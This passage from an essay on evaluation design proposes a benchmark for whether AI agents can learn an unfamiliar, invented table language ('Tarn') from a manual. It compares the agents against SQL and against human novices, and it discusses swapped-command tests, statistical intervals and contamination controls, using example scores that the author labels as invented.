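| Section and test | What stays the same | What is unfamiliar | Help given | Rival explanation that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tests: SWE-bench Verified in disguise | The bug and its tests | Names, wording and layout | The whole repository | The new names may make code harder to read |
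| Office software: Agent-Diff | The model and the tasks | A recent feature of Box | None, or a manual | The 13 tasks may be unusual |
| Changed rules: base-nine addition | The method of adding | The number base | A statement of the rule | Base nine may be harder for anyone |
| Rare languages: the esoteric languages | The problems | The language | A reference card and, in one study, a workspace | The languages are difficult by design |
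| New languages: Cangjie | The problems | Much of the language | Documentation and test runs | Extra attempts, or similarity to known languages |
| New tools: ScrambleToolBench | The tools and the tasks | Names and output labels | Error messages | The agent may stop too early |
| Supplied texts: the Kalamang grammar book | The sentences and the model | The language | A grammar, a word list and examples | Copying from the examples |
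| Supplied texts: CL-bench | Nothing, as there is no familiar version | Laws, games and manuals | The text | Long texts and strict grading |
| Games: ARC-AGI-3 | Nothing, as there is no familiar version | Goals, controls and rules | None | Practice on similar games |

The rare-language studies have the best-matched tasks and also show how much a workspace can matter. Agent-Diff and the Cangjie study compare the same model with and without documentation. ARC-AGI-3 has private games and human players, but it requires the agent to infer the rules. Sharma and colleagues point out that their test instead states each task explicitly, so the agent only has to work out how to do it.

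None of these studies combines a new tool, a familiar counterpart, tests with and without a manual, and a comparison with people. A single test could include all of these, but nobody appears to have run one, so the tool and scores in the following example are invented.

### Inventing the tool

The testers should invent the tool after the model's training has ended. A recent real product is riskier because, as with Cangjie, outsiders can't tell how much of it the model has seen.

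The manual for an invented tool can be short. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes a fictional programming language called Python 4, whose specification is only 1,055 words long. It covers a little invented history and fourteen language features, such as statements that end in two semicolons and lists that start at position 1.

Python 4 borrows too much from Python to test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar tool. Suppose instead that the testers invent Tarn, a small language for working with tables. A Tarn program opens a table, filters its rows and adds up the ones that remain. Two of its rules are unusual:

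- A filter stays in force when the program opens another table, until the command `release` ends it.
- The command `total` counts a marked row twice.

Someone who didn't write the manual should then solve every task with it, to catch the kinds of fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues used a strong model for this, but that also discards any task the model can't do, so people are a better choice.

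Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that the model failed three times without help. The testers shouldn't copy this rule, because it would make the manual look more useful than it is. A task that the model normally solves half the time would have only a one-in-eight chance of staying in the test.

### A familiar twin

Tarn's twin could be SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each task is a request in plain English, such as to find the total value of all orders over £100 in two tables. The agent answers it in SQL in one condition and in Tarn in the other, with the same data and marking script. The shortest solution to each task should need about the same number of commands in both languages.

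The programs with the original symbols and those with new ones should also be about the same length in tokens. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, the new symbols came from the rarely used Caucasian-Albanian script, which raised the median length of the human-written programs from 81 tokens to 142. A model might do worse on the longer programs partly because of their length. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* describes a simple precaution, which is to choose new symbols that are each a single token.

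### No manual, a manual, and practice

The model attempts the Tarn tasks under three conditions:

1. Without the manual, it gets the request, the data and a working copy of Tarn.
2. With the manual, it also gets a description of every command and rule, with a short example of each.
3. With the manual and practice, it first does 20 exercises, finds out which answers were right, and writes notes that it can keep.

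In every condition, the agent can run up to five programs per task. Each task starts in a new session, and only the agent's practice notes carry over, so it can't use what it discovered in earlier tasks. None of the practice exercises appear in the test. The agent also gets a manual and practice for SQL, so the comparison between the two languages is fair.

The test includes a practice condition because a model that fails at first may learn quickly from its mistakes, as GPT-5 did with the undocumented functions in Hallinan and colleagues' tests.

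A short quiz can check whether the model understands the manual. In *LLMs Lean on Priors*, the models had to match formal rules with plain-English descriptions, choosing from five options. Most scored nearly perfectly, so trouble reading the notation probably doesn't explain why they failed the later tasks.

How a manual presents the rules can still matter a great deal. That study used two notations, one of which breaks each step into smaller rules. With the meanings of familiar symbols swapped, Alibaba's QwQ 32B correctly predicted the results of 71% of short programs in the coarser notation but only 7% in the finer one. With the usual meanings, it scored 98% in both. Testers should try at least two versions of the Tarn manual before they conclude that a model can't learn the language.

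### People who know neither language

Tarn may be harder than SQL for reasons unrelated to familiarity, so people should do the same tasks. The testers recruit people who know neither language and randomly assign each person to Tarn or SQL. Everyone gets the same manual, exercises and number of runs as the model. If the Tarn group does worse, Tarn is probably harder to learn or use, because neither group had practised SQL beforehand.

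Experienced SQL programmers would be the wrong comparison group. Their experience would probably help them do much better in SQL than in Tarn, and subtracting that difference from the model's would hide the effect the testers want to measure.

### Swapping two commands

Tarn has two filters with ordinary names, `keep` and `drop`. In a second version of the language, the testers swap the two meanings in both the software and the manual. Suppose a table contains 3, 8, 5 and 12, and the task is to list the numbers over 6. In ordinary Tarn, `keep over 6` gives 8 and 12. In swapped Tarn, it gives 3 and 5, and the correct command is `drop over 6`.

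A model that writes `keep over 6` anyway has reverted to the usual meaning. The testers can count these reversions automatically by running every failed program in both versions of Tarn. A program that fails in swapped Tarn but passes in ordinary Tarn is almost certainly a reversion, while one that fails in both contains some other mistake. They should count reversions in first attempts and final answers separately, because an agent may revert once, see the wrong numbers and correct itself.

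*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test in Python. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `len` displays a list and `print` returns its length. The researchers made such swaps in 1,000 functions from GitHub and had chat models choose between code that followed the swap and code that ignored it. No model chose correctly more than 18% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models were systematically following the usual meanings of the names.

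Later models varied widely on this test. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) reports 1.65% for GPT-4o-mini but 94.0% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a tenth of the tasks. The tasks had been public since 2023, so R1 may have seen some of them. Still, a reasoning model can evidently avoid most reversions in short pieces of code.

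The swapped tasks should include some long programs, because these are harder. In *LLMs Lean on Priors*, swapping the symbols lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 100% to 97% on human-written programs with a median of 19 lines, and from 69% to 26% on machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines.

A third version of Tarn, with made-up names for the two commands, would help explain a low score. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 100% with the usual symbols, 84% with new ones and 41% with swapped ones, all in the same notation. The much larger drop with swapped symbols again points to interference from their old meanings.

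### Combining rules in new ways

The manual gives a separate example of each of the two unusual rules. Some tasks should require both rules at once, so that the model can't solve them by copying an example and changing the numbers.

Suppose a program uses `keep over 5` on one table, then opens a second table that contains an unmarked 3 and a marked 8. The task is to predict what `total` will print.

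| Rules applied | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 + 8 | 11 |
| Only the continuing filter | 8 | 8 |
| Only the double counting | 3 + 8 + 8 | 19 |
| Both | 8 + 8 | 16 |

A model that assumes Tarn works like SQL will answer 11, because an SQL filter applies only to the query that contains it. The other wrong answers also show which rule the model missed. These tasks have no exact equivalent in SQL, so the testers should report their results separately.

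As a related precaution, the Python 4 project demonstrated four of the language's rules in later training and gave no demonstrations of four others. Comparing the two groups can show whether a model applies rules that it has read about but never seen in use.

### Recording the conditions and retiring the tool

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a result means little without a description of the harness. Testers should record the model version, the reasoning setting, the available tools, the limits on runs and tokens, the cost, and everything the agent could carry from one session to the next. Sharma and colleagues give most of these details for their agents, including a limit of 32,000 output tokens per turn.

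The marking software needs checking as well. Miceli Barone and colleagues first reported that their training method raised GPT-4.1-nano's score on the Python swap test by 4.6 points. They later found that a bug in their marking software had let faulty examples into the training data. With the bug fixed, the method lowered the score by 0.3 points.

Sharma and Chopra plan to publish only overall results for their new private problems, and to date each round and keep it alongside the old ones. That is a good way to protect the problems, but the testers should also retire Tarn and invent another tool once they publish the manual or the tasks, because later models may train on what was published.

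### Two measures

The first measure is the learning gain:

**learning gain = new-tool score with the manual − new-tool score without it**

*LLMs Lean on Priors* uses much the same measure for formal rules, and its results show why the tool needs to be new. Because the language was a simplified form of C, GPT-5-mini scored 100% on short programs before it received any rules, which left it no room to improve. The measure can also be negative, as when Qwen2.5 32B fell from 50% to 29% after receiving the rules in one of the notations.

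The second measure is the adjusted familiarity gap:

**adjusted familiarity gap = (model's familiar score − model's new score) − (people's familiar score − people's new score)**

The first bracket is how much worse the model does with the new tool. The second is how much worse people do with it when they know neither tool, which is an estimate of how much harder the new tool inherently is. The model and the people must have the same help during testing.

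### A worked example

Suppose there are 200 tasks in each cell of this table, and that the SQL scores and the last column both come after practice:

| | SQL | Tarn, no manual | Tarn, manual | Tarn, manual and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 92% | 6% | 58% | 74% |
| People | 80% | | | 70% |

The learning gain is 58 − 6 = 52 points. Its 95% interval, which reflects the uncertainty from testing a limited number of tasks, is about ± 8 points, so the manual clearly helped. Practice added another 16 points, with an interval of about ± 9.

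The adjusted familiarity gap is:

**(92 − 74) − (80 − 70) = 18 − 10 = 8 points**

Using the model's 58% here would be wrong. It would give a gap of 24 points, but only because people had practised and the model had not.

The uncertainty of a score *p* from *n* tasks depends on *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The gap combines four scores, so their uncertainties add up:

**1.96 × √[(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 200] ≈ 0.11**

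The 95% interval is therefore 8 ± 11 points, or −3 to 19. The result is compatible with no gap and with a large one, so it doesn't show whether the model depends on familiarity beyond what Tarn's difficulty would explain. With 800 tasks per cell, the margin of error would shrink to about ±5.5 points. If the gap were still 8 points, the interval would run from 2.5 to 13.5, which would be reasonable evidence of a real gap.

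The conclusion can also depend on the scale used to measure the drop. The model's ratio of successes to failures falls about fourfold, from 11.5 in SQL to 2.8 in Tarn, while people's ratio falls less than twofold, from 4 to 2.3. On this scale, the difference between the two drops would be barely statistically significant, even with 200 tasks. The testers should choose the scale before they see the results.

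### When results are not independent

These intervals assume that the results are independent, which is often untrue. If ten people produced the 200 results in a cell by doing 20 tasks each, a person who misunderstood one rule might fail many of their tasks.

A standard correction is:

**effective number of results = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]**

Here *m* is the number of tasks per person and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. If *m* is 20 and *r* is 0.1, the 200 results are equivalent to about 69 independent ones. Applying this correction to the two human scores widens the interval for the adjusted gap from ± 11 points to about ± 16.

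AI agents have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 scored 80% in Brainfuck, with an interval of about ± 10 points. That interval treats the 80 problems as independent, even though the agent reused its own code throughout the session. Dou and colleagues report that 51.1% of the tasks in CL-bench depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

Starting each Tarn task in a new session removes most of this dependence, but one mistake in the practice notes could still spoil every later answer. The model should therefore repeat the practice stage several times, with a different share of the test tasks each time. The remaining dependence can be handled as Liu and colleagues do. Several of their tasks can involve the same function, so they calculate intervals by resampling whole functions instead of individual tasks. Using the same tasks in SQL and Tarn can also help, because differences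 in difficulty between tasks partly cancel out.

Even 800 tasks in Tarn would show only how well the model learns Tarn, and it might do much better or worse with another new tool. Eight invented tools with 100 tasks each would give a better idea of how it handles new tools in general.

At CL-bench's rate of just over five expert hours per task, writing 800 tasks would take about 4,200 hours. Short Tarn tasks should be much quicker to write, and software could generate variations of them, but variations of one task aren't independent either.

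### What the results would mean

| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| High score without the manual | Tarn resembles something the model knows, or is easy to discover by experiment |
| Low without the manual, high with it | The model can learn this tool by reading |
| Low with the manual, high after practice | The model needs feedback, or the manual is unclear |
| Low in every condition, while people do well | The model can't learn the tool in this harness |
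| Low for both the model and people | The tool is too hard or the manual is poor |
| High in ordinary Tarn, many reversions in swapped Tarn | Usual meanings override the manual |
| High on single rules, low on combinations | The model copies examples, or struggles with several steps |
| Small adjusted gap with a narrow interval | Familiarity gives the model little extra advantage on these tasks |

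The best evidence of learning would be a large learning gain, few reversions and a good score on the combined rules. The adjusted gap instead shows whether the model's SQL score overstates how well it would handle a comparable new tool. A model could learn Tarn well and still have a large gap because it is exceptionally good at SQL.

Several of these results need a follow-up test. If the model does badly in every condition, the testers should give it more runs and let it keep its notes between tasks, since both changes have turned very low scores into high ones in other tests. If it fails the tasks that combine rules, they can give it SQL tasks with the same number of steps. Failing those too would suggest that it has a general problem with longer tasks.

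The testers should also look at how the model succeeds. It might write each program in SQL first and then translate it, as the strongest agents wrote Python to produce Brainfuck. The model would still have to learn Tarn's rules, but its success would be weaker evidence of how it would do with a tool that has no close relative.

### Controlling what the model has seen

The human comparison gives only an estimate of how much harder Tarn is than SQL. A developer could avoid relying on that estimate by training two copies of a model and including documents about Tarn in the training data of only one. Both copies would then do the same Tarn tasks. Any clear difference in their results would come from exposure, and the developer would not need a twin or human scores. Sharma and Chopra recommend this kind of experiment for separating rarity from difficulty.

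The Python 4 project shows how to produce the documents. Four language models wrote 76 types of document about the fictional language, including tutorials, forum posts, office memos and news articles. Each document went through one round of criticism and rewriting, and the researchers then removed near-duplicates. Outsiders could do the same with an open model such as Olmo 3, though the results might not apply to the strongest closed models.

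### Limits of the test

Every usable tool resembles existing ones in some way. Tarn has tables, filters and totals, so a model that has learned these from SQL will find Tarn easier. Making the tool stranger would reduce this advantage, but a fair twin would be harder to find, and the tool might be closer to Brainfuck than to anything people use at work. The test can therefore measure only how well a model learns a tool that is new in particular ways.

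Human novices also bring experience to the test. People who have used spreadsheets may expect a filter to stay on until someone removes it. If this helps them more in Tarn than in SQL, the human difference will be too small and the adjusted gap too large. The testers should ask participants what software they have used and check whether it affects their scores.

Developers could also train a model on thousands of other invented languages, which might make it better at using manuals in general, as with Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned models. A high score would then be weaker evidence of how well the model would handle tools that work differently or have no manual.

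Finally, outsiders can't check a private test for faulty tasks or confirm that its manual is fair. If the testers have to run the test through a company's online service, they may also be able to use each tool only once. Independent reviewers could examine the material under a confidentiality agreement. Before the test, the testers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Once the testers retire the tool and release all the files, outsiders can use the fingerprint to confirm that the files are unchanged, then look for mistakes in the tasks.
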